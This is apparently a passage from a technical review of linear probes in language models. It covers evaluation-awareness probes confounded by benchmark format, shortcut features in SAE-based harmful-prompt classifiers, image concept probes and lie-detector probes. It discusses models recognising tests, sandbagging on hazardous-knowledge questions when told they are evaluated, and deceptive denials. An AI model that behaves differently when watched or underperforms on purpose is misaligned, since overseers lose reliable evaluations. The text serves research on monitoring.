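Sahoo and colleagues could not separate reasoning from format because their datasets lacked the combinations of the two needed to do so. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built the equivalent combinations for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is taking a test rather than serving a user.

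Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging, or refuse harmful requests that it would otherwise carry out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often. Researchers can ask a model whether it is being tested, but asking suggests that it is. A probe avoids this problem because it needs only the model's activations.

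The grading instructions in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguish between believing that a question comes from a test and believing that the user is testing the model. When a student pastes an exam question into a chatbot, the chatbot has reason to believe only the first.

### A probe built from yes-or-no answers

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built their main probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 203 direct questions to the model about whether it is being evaluated. They filled in "yes" as the answer to each question, then "no", and took the difference between the average activations at the answer. They built one probe at each of the model's 80 layers and kept the one that best separated "testing" from "deployment" prompts in the Situational Awareness Dataset.

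This probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on those prompts. Prompt length alone reached 0.584, a count of special characters 0.598, and a random direction 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than spurious correlations. They then ran it on four sets of prompts that test models for deception, and it flagged 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in each set as test-like. This suggested that models could recognise many safety tests as artificial.

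Length and special characters are weak baselines, however. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on word counts alone, using 400 prompts from the same part of the dataset, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. The testing prompts are multiple-choice questions, full of words such as "choices", while the deployment prompts are requests from real users. Noël points out that comparing this classifier with the probe is unfair, because the classifier was trained on these labels and the probe was not. But the result means that any direction related to format or source can separate the two classes.

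Nguyen and colleagues also trained a probe on questions about whether factual statements are true, with no mention of testing, and it still scored 0.795 on the same prompts. Most of the main probe's score may therefore be achievable without any information about evaluation.

Choosing the best of many layers also raises the score of a meaningless direction. Noël measured this effect for similar probes that Manek built from 204 questions with the answer letter swapped. He flipped the sign of each question's difference at random before averaging, which destroys the direction's meaning, and again took the best layer. The published score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5. In four Qwen2.5 models, the scrambled directions reached 70 to 116% of the published score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, and the scrambled directions averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending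 on the prompt layout. Nguyen and colleagues tested their random control direction only at the probe's chosen layer, so its score was not raised in this way.

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe flagged often had more structure or formatting. It wrongly flagged mathematical requests from real users that resemble benchmark questions, such as one to find the least common values in a list.

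### Crossing context with format

To find out whether a probe follows format, Devbunova used a *crossed design*, a dataset that contains every combination of the concept and the suspected correlate. Here the concept is the context, evaluation or deployment, and the correlate is the format, benchmark or casual:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
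| **Casual format** | opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning | opening requests from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats |

DeepSeek-V3, another language model, first sorted the user requests by the benchmark they could fit and left out those that fitted none. It then rewrote the rest as multiple-choice questions or word problems, under instructions to keep the original intent and not to mention an evaluation.

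The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user requests. Devbunova therefore divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of user requests for each bin, which gave 1,076 texts of each kind. Devbunova did not match the other two cells, where the rewritten requests are slightly longer and the dialogue lines shorter.

The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe trained on benchmark questions against user requests, the usual contrast in this field, in which format and context are perfectly confounded. The paired probe trained on all four cells, with context as the label. At layer 24, the probes classified these shares of each cell as "evaluation":

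| | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | User requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | evaluation | evaluation | deployment | deployment |
| Standard probe | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired probe | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts by their format in both cells missing from its training data. Probes at the other reported layers gave nearly the same result, flagging 94.3 to 94.6% of the rewritten requests.

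Two further results help narrow down which part of the format matters. When DeepSeek-V3 made the user requests formal and academic but left them as free text, the standard probe flagged about 0% of them, so it wasn't detecting a formal tone. In the multiple-choice rewrites, some questions included a filled-in answer by mistake, and the probe flagged only 55 to 70% of the rewrites. After Devbunova removed the answers, it flagged 94 to 95%. Since the probe reads only the last token, it may have relied heavily on how a prompt ends.

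The 94.5% counts as an error only because the labels are based on where each text came from. Nothing in a four-option question shows that it began as a user's request, and a person who saw it would probably guess that it came from a test. The experiment therefore shows that the standard probe doesn't detect the context as the labels define it. It can't show whether the probe detects the layout itself or the model's belief, based on the layout, that the question comes from a test.

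### Whether the second probe found context

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept once format no longer predicted the label. Format alone can't explain the probe's results, but each of the four cells still has its own source, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources instead.

The dialogue lines make this likely. Devbunova kept only the first turn of each MuTual dialogue, which removed the task that made it a test. The remaining line might be a remark like "You look tired today". The model cannot tell that such a line comes from an evaluation, yet the paired probe labelled every one correctly. The probe could do this by detecting that the line is short or that it isn't a request to an assistant. Within the benchmark format, it could separate questions written for the benchmarks from DeepSeek-V3's rewrites by their style or subject. The 80/20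 train-test split does not rule this out, because the same four sources appear in both parts.

A linear probe has no difficulty combining such cues. Write BE and BD for the average activations of the benchmark-format evaluation and deployment texts, and CE and CD for the casual ones. Suppose first that context and format each shift the activation by a fixed amount. The four averages then form a parallelogram:

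BE + CD = CE + BD

The scores of any linear probe satisfy the same equation, so no probe could put BE and CD above its threshold and CE and BD below it, because the two pairs of scores would have different sums. But if each source shifts the activations in its own way, the four averages generally don't lie in one plane, and a linear probe can give them any four scores. It can then divide the sources into any two groups, including meaningless ones.

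As a control, a researcher could train a probe to separate benchmark questions and user requests from dialogue lines and rewritten requests, a grouping that matches neither context nor format. If this probe also scored near 100%, the paired probe's success would be no evidence that it had found context. The control's high score wouldn't show that the network fails to represent context, because networks sometimes encode such XOR combinations alongside the basic features. A harder test would train the probe on the two benchmark-format cells and test it on the two casual ones.

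Devbunova also tested the probes on two other sources, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), which are collections of harmful requests for safety testing. Neither probe classified any of these prompts as evaluation.

If the paired probe learned to recognize its training sources, that would explain why it classified all 920 safety prompts as deployment and all the dialogue lines as evaluation. The probe was wrong about every safety prompt if context means where the text came from. If context instead means what the model could believe from the text, the model might take the safety prompts for deployment because they look like real requests. But the 100% on dialogue lines is then hard to explain, because those lines look even less like a test.

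### The same grid and a set of rewrites

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's grid in a study of 37 open models. The researchers first asked the models whether a prompt was an evaluation. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.508 on the grid, where it was right about most benchmark questions and wrong about nearly all rewritten requests. The best model on the grid reached 0.622. Format therefore skews the models' own answers as well as the probes' predictions.

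They also tested difference-of-means probes, built by Nguyen and colleagues' method, on the grid in ten Gemma models. These probes couldn't have memorised the grid's sources, because they weren't trained on them. Their AUROC averaged over all layers was only 0.459 to 0.601. At the best layer it was 0.631 to 0.752, which might suggest a signal beyond format, but picking the best layer favours directions that score well by chance.

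The sizes of the cells matter too. Suppose that a share p of the evaluation texts and a share q of the deployment texts are in benchmark format. A probe that detects only format then has an AUROC of

½ + (p − q)/2

This is 0.5 when the two shares are equal and 0.7 when p = 0.7 and q = 0.3. Nayan and colleagues note that the grid's classes are unevenly mixed, so an AUROC computed within each format would be more informative.

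Their main evidence that the probe detects more than format comes from rewriting the prompts. They trained a logistic-regression probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with the Situational Awareness Dataset, then tested it on rewritten versions of the held-out prompts. The model's accuracy at telling testing from deployment fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.983 and 0.991. They conclude that the rewrites disrupt the model's answers but leave its internal representation intact.

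But these rewrites only add text. One adds an instruction to answer in a fixed data format, and the others begin with a statement that the assistant is being tested. Both classes receive the same addition, and each prompt keeps its original question, with its choices or its request. The word cues that gave Noël's classifier a score of 0.993 therefore remain.

The added statement could even count against their interpretation. If the probe tracked the model's belief about being tested, telling the model that every prompt is a test should have made the two classes harder to separate. But the classes stayed almost perfectly separable, as we would expect if the probe detected where the original question came from.

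### Sixteen matched pairs

Heidari and colleagues built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts rather than from benchmark questions. Each pair presents the same task in two framings. One prompt might open with "You are talking to a real user" and the other with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Heidari and colleagues argue that surface features of the datasets are unlikely to dominate the difference-of-means direction, because the two prompts in each pair match in topic, style and length.

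They tested it on six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The evaluation prompts came from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and the deployment prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model.

The matching controls what goes into the direction, but not how the test prompts differ. MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. A direction can separate them whenever it isn't orthogonal to the difference between their average activations, even if the overlap has nothing to do with evaluation. In several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the benchmark prompts scored as more deployment-like than the real conversations.

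Heidari and colleagues report that random directions did not separate the datasets in the same way, so chance is a poor explanation. But a random direction also lacks the ordinary content of phrases like "real user" and "AI evaluator", such as the difference between a person and a machine. A better control would use directions from equally matched pairs on another subject, such as talking to a friend or to a teacher.

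They also checked whether models mentioned being evaluated more often on prompts that the probe scored as more evaluation-like. Across all layers and models, the rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. This is weak evidence against the probe, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness, which leaves little variation to predict.

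### One concept and 36 directions

Matched pairs keep the task constant, but the researcher still has to choose the words that mark a prompt as an evaluation. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, combined them in all 36 ways, and put identical task text inside each.

For each combination, he calculated the difference-of-means direction in ten models. Two directions calculated for the same combination from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. The similarity between directions from different combinations averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

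The construction explains why the tasks matter so little. If a framing shifts the activation by about the same amount whatever the task, subtraction cancels the task and leaves

θ = e − d

where e is the shift from the evaluation framing and d is the shift from the deployment framing. One task is then nearly enough to determine the direction, and more tasks only estimate the same difference between two phrases more precisely. In Noël's data, a direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set.

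He also found that about 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. The average cosine of 0.37 includes pairs of directions that share one framing. For pairs that share none, these percentages imply a cosine of about 0.27.

The common part of the directions is the best candidate for a general evaluation signal in these experiments, but it could also come from vocabulary that the framings share. Noël makes no claim about whether models represent being tested. A researcher could average the directions from many differently worded framings to strengthen the common part relative to the rest, then test it on prompts with none of the shared vocabulary.

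The choice of framing can determine whether evaluation-awareness scores appear to rise or fall with model size, a question on which earlier studies disagreed. In four Qwen2.5 models, Noël kept one evaluation framing and changed only the deployment framing, and the correlation between score and model size went from +0.94 to −0.82. Across all 36 combinations of framings, the correlation was positive in 21 and negative in 15. Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but the slopes were reproducible across separate halves of the test prompts.

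The reliability of a score based on one framing was 0.018, where 1 means the differences between scores come entirely from the models. Adding test prompts without limit would raise this to only 0.021, while adding framings would raise it to 0.541. Across the three model families for which Noël calculated it, reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263, well below the customary 0.80.

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models and found only one significant correlation among the 15 pairs. The probe score had a correlation of −0.11 with how well the models recognised evaluation transcripts. They infer that evaluation awareness is a set of separate, weakly related traits rather than one capability. But a measure's expected correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability. The limit is 0.51 for a reliability of 0.263, and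 0.13 for a reliability of 0.018. The probe's reliability may be higher in a more varied set of models, but the weak correlations don't by themselves show that there are several kinds of awareness. They do support the advice not to treat any one score as a measure of evaluation awareness as a whole.

### Adding the direction to the activations

Three of these studies also used their probes' directions to steer models. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that it was under evaluation and should therefore do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the loss. Telling the model in one sentence that it was in deployment and had nothing to fear recovered 83%. The model could evidently use information about whether it was being evaluated, but apparently not along the directions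 that the probes had found.

Heidari and colleagues got a clearer effect when they pushed the activations towards the evaluation side of their direction. Another language model rated from 0 to 3 how far the answers showed awareness of being evaluated, and the average rating rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The direction can therefore make a model talk about evaluation, which is evidence that it carries more than format. But since the direction comes from phrases like "AI evaluator", the models may only be repeating an idea that the researchers inserted. The result doesn't show that the models activate the same direction when given a real benchmark question.

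Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once. Steering towards evaluation lowered the model's AUROC on the chat transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random vector of the same size left it at 0.685. Steering away from evaluation lowered it to 0.601, but the random vector lowered it almost as much, to 0.608.

The effect of steering on safety is harder to reconcile with a direction for evaluation awareness. Steering towards evaluation raised the success rate of harmful HarmBench requests by 7.5 percentage points. But when Nayan and colleagues told models that a grader would assess the response, average compliance with harmful requests across 35 models fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. Adding the direction therefore seems to have the opposite effect to telling a model about the evaluation, although the steering result comes from a single model, which may differ from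 the average.

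## A classifier of harmful biology prompts that read academic formatting

Devbunova could test for format because the benchmark's layout was already an obvious possible spurious correlate. Researchers can also inspect a trained probe to see what it responds to, which may reveal correlates that nobody had thought of. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic did this with classifiers for harmful biology prompts. They reported the results in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary note that they ask readers to treat like experiments shared at a lab meeting.

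### Reading a probe through a sparse autoencoder

An ordinary probe's weights are hard to interpret. There are several thousand of them, and a single entry of an activation rarely stands for anything a person could name. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites an activation in terms that are easier to interpret. Its encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum:

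x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + c

Each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, zᵢ is the amount of that direction in x, and c is a constant. Training uses no labels. It rewards accurate reconstruction of x and penalises having many nonzero zᵢ at once.

Anthropic's note calls the numbers zᵢ features, but many researchers call them *latents*. *Latents* is clearer here because a latent need not match any one feature of the text. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active.

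A probe can take the latents as input instead of the raw activation, with one weight for each latent. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets most of these weights to exactly zero. The researcher can then inspect the latents whose weights are not zero.

### A large weight on formatting

Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. The training prompts were synthetic. Some classifiers used raw activations from the middle layer of a language model, and others used latents. The two kinds performed about equally well on several synthetic test sets and one human-written set.

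The researchers often found that one of the most influential latents was active on instructions for formatting an academic publication and had a large weight towards "harmless". Formatting has no obvious bearing on whether a request is harmful, but in three of the synthetic datasets, the latent was active in 10–15% of the prompts, and a strong majority of these were harmless.

A correlate this rare can earn a large weight while contributing little to the overall score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the prompts are harmful and that the latent is active in 20% of the harmless prompts and 4% of the harmful ones, which is 12% overall. A classifier that used only this latent would have an AUROC of

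½ + (0.20 − 0.04)/2 = 0.58

This is barely better than guessing. But when the latent is active, the prompt is five times as likely to be harmless as harmful, so a classifier that has other evidence still improves by using the latent too. Many small shortcuts like this could together make the task easy, though formatting alone would not.

The researchers then set the latent to zero in every example and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most of the synthetic sets and stayed about the same on the human-written set. The latent had helped on the synthetic sets only because they contained the same accidental link as the training set, so the drop does not suggest, as a drop on held-out data usually would, that the deleted information was useful for detecting harm.

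The human-written set would not have revealed the shortcut either, because the shortcut neither helped nor visibly hurt the average score there. But Bricken and colleagues confirmed that it made both kinds of classifier unreliable on harmful prompts, so the problem was not specific to the autoencoder.

*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in text classifiers, separates finding a correlation in the data from testing whether the classifier relies on it. In the biology experiment, the counts of harmful and harmless prompts establish the correlation, and the latent's large weight is evidence of reliance. Retraining without the latent instead measures how well other information can replace it. If several latents had responded to formatting, the retrained classifier could have switched to another one, and its performance might not have fallen.

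Shortcuts may also have affected the comparison between methods. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt worked best on the synthetic sets, while using only the last token worked better on the human-written set. Bricken and colleagues suggest that taking the maximum makes it easier to overfit to the synthetic data because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. They also suggest that spurious correlations could contribute to the difference.

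They also found signs that latents can generalise better. On one synthetic set translated into other languages and encodings, the classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. But the translated prompts came from the synthetic data, and formatting instructions can survive translation. Later evidence is less favourable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested probes for whether a model treats a question as answerable, and found that latents that worked well on one dataset transferred unevenly to others. Probes on raw activations also varied widely.

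### Finding shortcuts without an autoencoder

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a similar problem in 2025 while building probes for harmful intent. Their harmful prompts came from HarmBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while some Alpaca prompts were questions. They removed this and other formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets, before training their final probes.

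Smith and colleagues point out that this cleaning also helped the linear probes they were comparing with the autoencoder. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks from linear probing alone, unless they had read through the data. The autoencoder doesn't have to belong to the model that the probe will monitor, because the aim is to learn about the dataset.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether simpler methods could do the same job. They collected 113 classification datasets and ran them through Gemma-2-9B. For the inspection, they used an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, of which 114 are active on average. For each dataset, they found the single latent that best predicted the label and had GPT-4o describe it. The table gives some of the results:

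| What the label records | What the latent seems to respond to | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an athlete plays basketball | basketball teams, players and terms | 0.94 |
| Whether a question concerns causes | questions, especially those beginning with "Why?" | 0.95 |
| Whether a headline dates from the Obama administration | strings of numbers | 0.78 |
| Whether ChatGPT or a person wrote a text | full stops and other punctuation | 0.82 |
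| The category of a news article (three datasets) | the length of the text | 0.99 |

The scores do not separate the relevant latents from the irrelevant ones. Text length scores higher than basketball vocabulary. The "Why?" latent is harder to judge because the word does indicate a question about causes, but a probe that relied on it would miss "What led to the war?"

In the ChatGPT example, a baseline probe would have revealed the same shortcut. After noticing that the best latent was active mostly on punctuation, Kantamneni and colleagues checked the last token of each text, the only one their probes used. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The team then ran an ordinary logistic-regression probe, trained on the same task, on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and listed the tokens with the highest average scores. These were also mostly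 punctuation.

Both methods also turned up possible labeling errors in CoLA, a standard set of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent was active on apparently ungrammatical sentences that CoLA labels as correct, and logistic regression picked out similar sentences. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of 1,000 labels, compared with 13% in an earlier check by native speakers. On the disputed sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than the trained probes did.

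However, some of these disputed labels are probably right. The language models marked "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" as ungrammatical, though it is unusual but grammatical English. The latent was also active on this sentence. Perhaps the models and the latent both respond partly to unusual word order, which correlates with bad grammar. If so, 25% is too high, and the latent's advantage comes partly from making the same mistake as the judges.

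Probes on latents rarely classified better than the baselines. They beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. Using each latent's maximum over the prompt, as in Anthropic's note, raised this share to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% once the baselines included a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Anthropic had compared its method with the maximum of each raw activation entry, which Kantamneni and colleagues found to be a weak baseline.

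*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a later post, qualifies the result on shortcuts. It reports that shortcuts were considerably easier to find in practice with an autoencoder, because public tools already provide descriptions of its latents. It also predicts that the baseline will fail on some datasets, for example when the shortcut is only the second or third most important thing the probe uses. A list of top-scoring tokens mainly shows what dominates a probe's score, so it could miss a correlate like the formatting latent in the biology classifier, which was active in at most 15% of prompts.

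### Concept directions in an image model

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues inspected probes for images, where a researcher can see which part of the input contributes to the score. They probed the activations of ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. Each standard probe was a logistic regression trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. Image researchers call the direction of such a probe a *concept activation vector*.

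Their most striking experiment trains a probe without showing it the concept. For horses, it works as follows:

1. Train a standard probe for horses.
2. Run it on further images without horses until it has wrongly flagged 50 of them.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on images with and without horses.

Averaged over all 148 objects, the standard probes were 81% accurate and the second probes 74%, although the second probes had not been trained on the object. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in similar rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the standard probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

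The way the false positives were selected weakens this argument. Suppose a probe pointed exactly along the horse direction, and images without horses differed only by random noise. The images the probe wrongly flagged would be those with the most noise along that direction. A second probe trained on them would therefore find the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1, even though the dataset contained no correlates. Real false positives may also resemble horses in relevant ways, as a donkey does. The experiment does show that a probe can reach good accuracy without any examples of its concept, but the similarity of 0.62 doesn't measure the share due to shortcuts.

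Changing the backgrounds gives better evidence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut the objects out of the test images and placed them on random backgrounds that did not contain the concept. They call accuracy on these images *hard accuracy*. They also calculated a *segmentation score*, which is the share of the probe's positive contributions that comes from inside the object's outline. This can be calculated because a linear probe's score is a sum over positions in the image.

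| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Trained to match the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Same, with equal weights at all positions | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the two usual methods lost nearly all their advantage over guessing when the background changed. Some of the loss may have come from the edited images looking artificial, which could disturb the network's activations for any probe. But the probes trained on outlines lost much less, which suggests that reliance on the background caused a large part of the loss. The outline probes also did worst on ordinary images, as the cleaner probes did in the side-effect example.

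A third measure, *augmentation robustness*, tests how much a probe's score moves under changes that should not affect the concept, such as mirroring the image or removing its colour. If an edit changes the activation by Δ and the probe's direction w has length 1, the measure is

R = 1 − |w · Δ| / ‖Δ‖

averaged over images. A value of 1 means that the edit leaves the score unchanged. Logistic regression scored 0.938 for changes of background and 0.978 to 0.989 for the other edits. These values look high, but a random direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions would average about 0.992, because it is almost at a right angle to any given change. The measure is useful for comparing probes, not for deciding whether one of them is good.

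Visualisations showed that the standard car probe responded to roads, vegetation and buildings, while the one trained on outlines responded more to shiny metal. The building probe often gave weight to an upper corner of the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that it used the corner to detect sky, and so whether the photograph was taken outdoors, though they are puzzled that the rest of the sky was not highlighted too. This shortcut was not obvious in other visualisations.

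The probes had still partly captured their concepts. Moving the activations of dog images slightly along the dog direction raised the predicted probability of dog breeds in about 70% of cases, compared with about 50% for unrelated classes. So a direction can have a sensible effect on the network's output even if it also contains a lot of background.

### Correlates that inspection can miss

Researchers tend to examine directions they found without labels because they have to work out what each one means. A supervised probe already has a name, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias. Inspecting the probe can give the researcher a specific rival explanation to test, such as formatting or a patch of sky. Finding no such explanation is much weaker evidence about what the probe detects.

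The descriptions of latents can be wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher who trusted this description would have discarded a relevant latent. In another test, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by their relevance to the phrase "living room". The model ranked last a latent described as concerning laboratory equipment, but that latent had the highest AUROC of the eight when the prompts were translated into French.

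The latents may also mix a concept with its correlate. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that correlations between features can lead autoencoders to learn incorrect latents. The L1 penalty also selects more or less arbitrarily among latents that carry similar information, a known weakness of sparse probes that *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) raises. If two latents respond to formatting, the penalty may give one of them a weight of zero, so a zero weight on one formatting latent does not mean that formatting has no influence.

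An autoencoder's latents also fail to reconstruct part of each activation, called the residual. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the residual, and it did about as well as the classifiers trained on latents or on raw activations. They did not investigate why, but they suggest that training shrinks the latents' values and so leaves traces of every latent in the residual. Whatever the reason, a probe on raw activations can use information missing from the list of latents.

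When inspection does find a correlate, the researcher can try to remove it. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests this on a classifier that has learned both a person's profession and a misleading link with gender. Researchers set a few gender-related latents to zero and measure how much the classifier improves. In a discussion of Smith and colleagues' results, Marks argued that removing the correlate this way is more valuable than discovering it, because it requires no labelled data that separates gender from profession. He also acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the texts works well on this task.

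Removing correlates does not guarantee that a probe transfers. For the "living room" task, keeping only the most relevant of the eight latents raised the AUROC on French prompts by only 0.024. That latent detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, but its AUROC in French was only 0.64, and it did not activate on the French translation of "living room". The latent's description was accurate and the probe's weight was on the right concept, so inspecting the probe on English text would not have revealed the problem.

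## Probes for truth and lying, and the correlates they follow

Research on lie detectors for language models began with short written statements, which a probe only has to classify as true or false. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network that could do this from a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these probes misclassified negated versions of the sentences they were trained on, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recount in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*.

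### Truth in sentences with "not"

Four statements about Paris show how this can happen:

| Statement | True? (t) | Do the city and country belong together? (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |

The second property, the association between city and country, is the XOR of truth and negation from Marks's experiments, which equals truth in affirmative sentences. In the earlier two-feature model, we can give truth strength a and this association strength b.

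A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative sentences follows both truth and the association. In negated sentences the association is the opposite of truth, so a true sentence has an average score of a² − b², as when two features conflict. The probe's AUROC is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below √2·(a² − b²)/√(a² + b²).

| Strength of truth (a) | Strength of association (b) | AUROC on negated sentences |
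|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.03 |

All three probes have an AUROC of at least 0.999 on affirmative sentences. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences removes the ambiguity because the association then cancels out in the class averages.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replied to Levinstein and Herrmann that the failure depends more on the language model than on the probe. They trained four kinds of probe, three of them linear, on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors. They then tested each probe on the negated versions of the same facts and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success:

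| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four kinds of probe did about equally well. This supports the view that the model matters, and it fits the two-feature calculation, where identical training sentences give a good probe or an inverted one depending on a and b. But the bar for success is so low that the probe in the middle row of the calculation would pass with an AUROC of 0.58, although it would be nearly useless. The training data also still matters, because the model's encoding determines which feature the probe follows only when the training sentences leave that open, as affirmative sentences do.

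Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so they conclude that the truth direction comes from pretraining, not the probe. However, pretraining also teaches a model which cities go with which countries, so this control can't show whether the probe is detecting truth or that association.

### What a lie detector could be detecting

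When the model writes the statement itself, true and false are no longer enough as labels. At least four properties can go with the word "lie":

- The statement is false.
- The model takes the statement to be false. Researchers usually check this by asking the same question when the model has no reason to lie.
- The prompt instructs the model to lie.
- The model intends to deceive someone. This is the hardest to establish, since nobody has an agreed test for a language model's intentions.

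Each property can occur without some of the others:

| Case | False | Model takes it to be false | Instructed | Intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | yes | no | no | no |
| A game of "wrong answers only" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Denying an insider trade, unprompted | yes | yes | no | yes |
| True answer chosen to mislead | no | no | no | yes |
| True statement after an instruction to lie | no | no | yes | unclear |

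Common training sets merge several of these columns. In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight earlier probes, along with a version of one of them that they adapted to chat. All are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data:

| Probe | Contrast in the training data |
|---|---|
| Statements (Marks, Bürger) | true against false statements about cities and Spanish words, with and without "not" |
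| Statements in chat | the same statements as replies to a request for a fact |
| Instructions (Zou) | one true statement after an instruction to be honest or untruthful |
| Instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | the same, with "dishonest" for "untruthful" |
| Role-play (Goldowsky-Dill) | characters with a reason to tell the truth or to deceive |
| "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | honest answers under an instruction to be honest, deceptive ones under an instruction to deceive |
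| DolusChat (Cundy) | two answers to one prompt, which repeat or contradict the facts in it |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" (MacDiarmid) | the answers "yes" and "no" |
| "Are you being deceptive?" (Goldowsky-Dill) | the answers "yes" and "no" |

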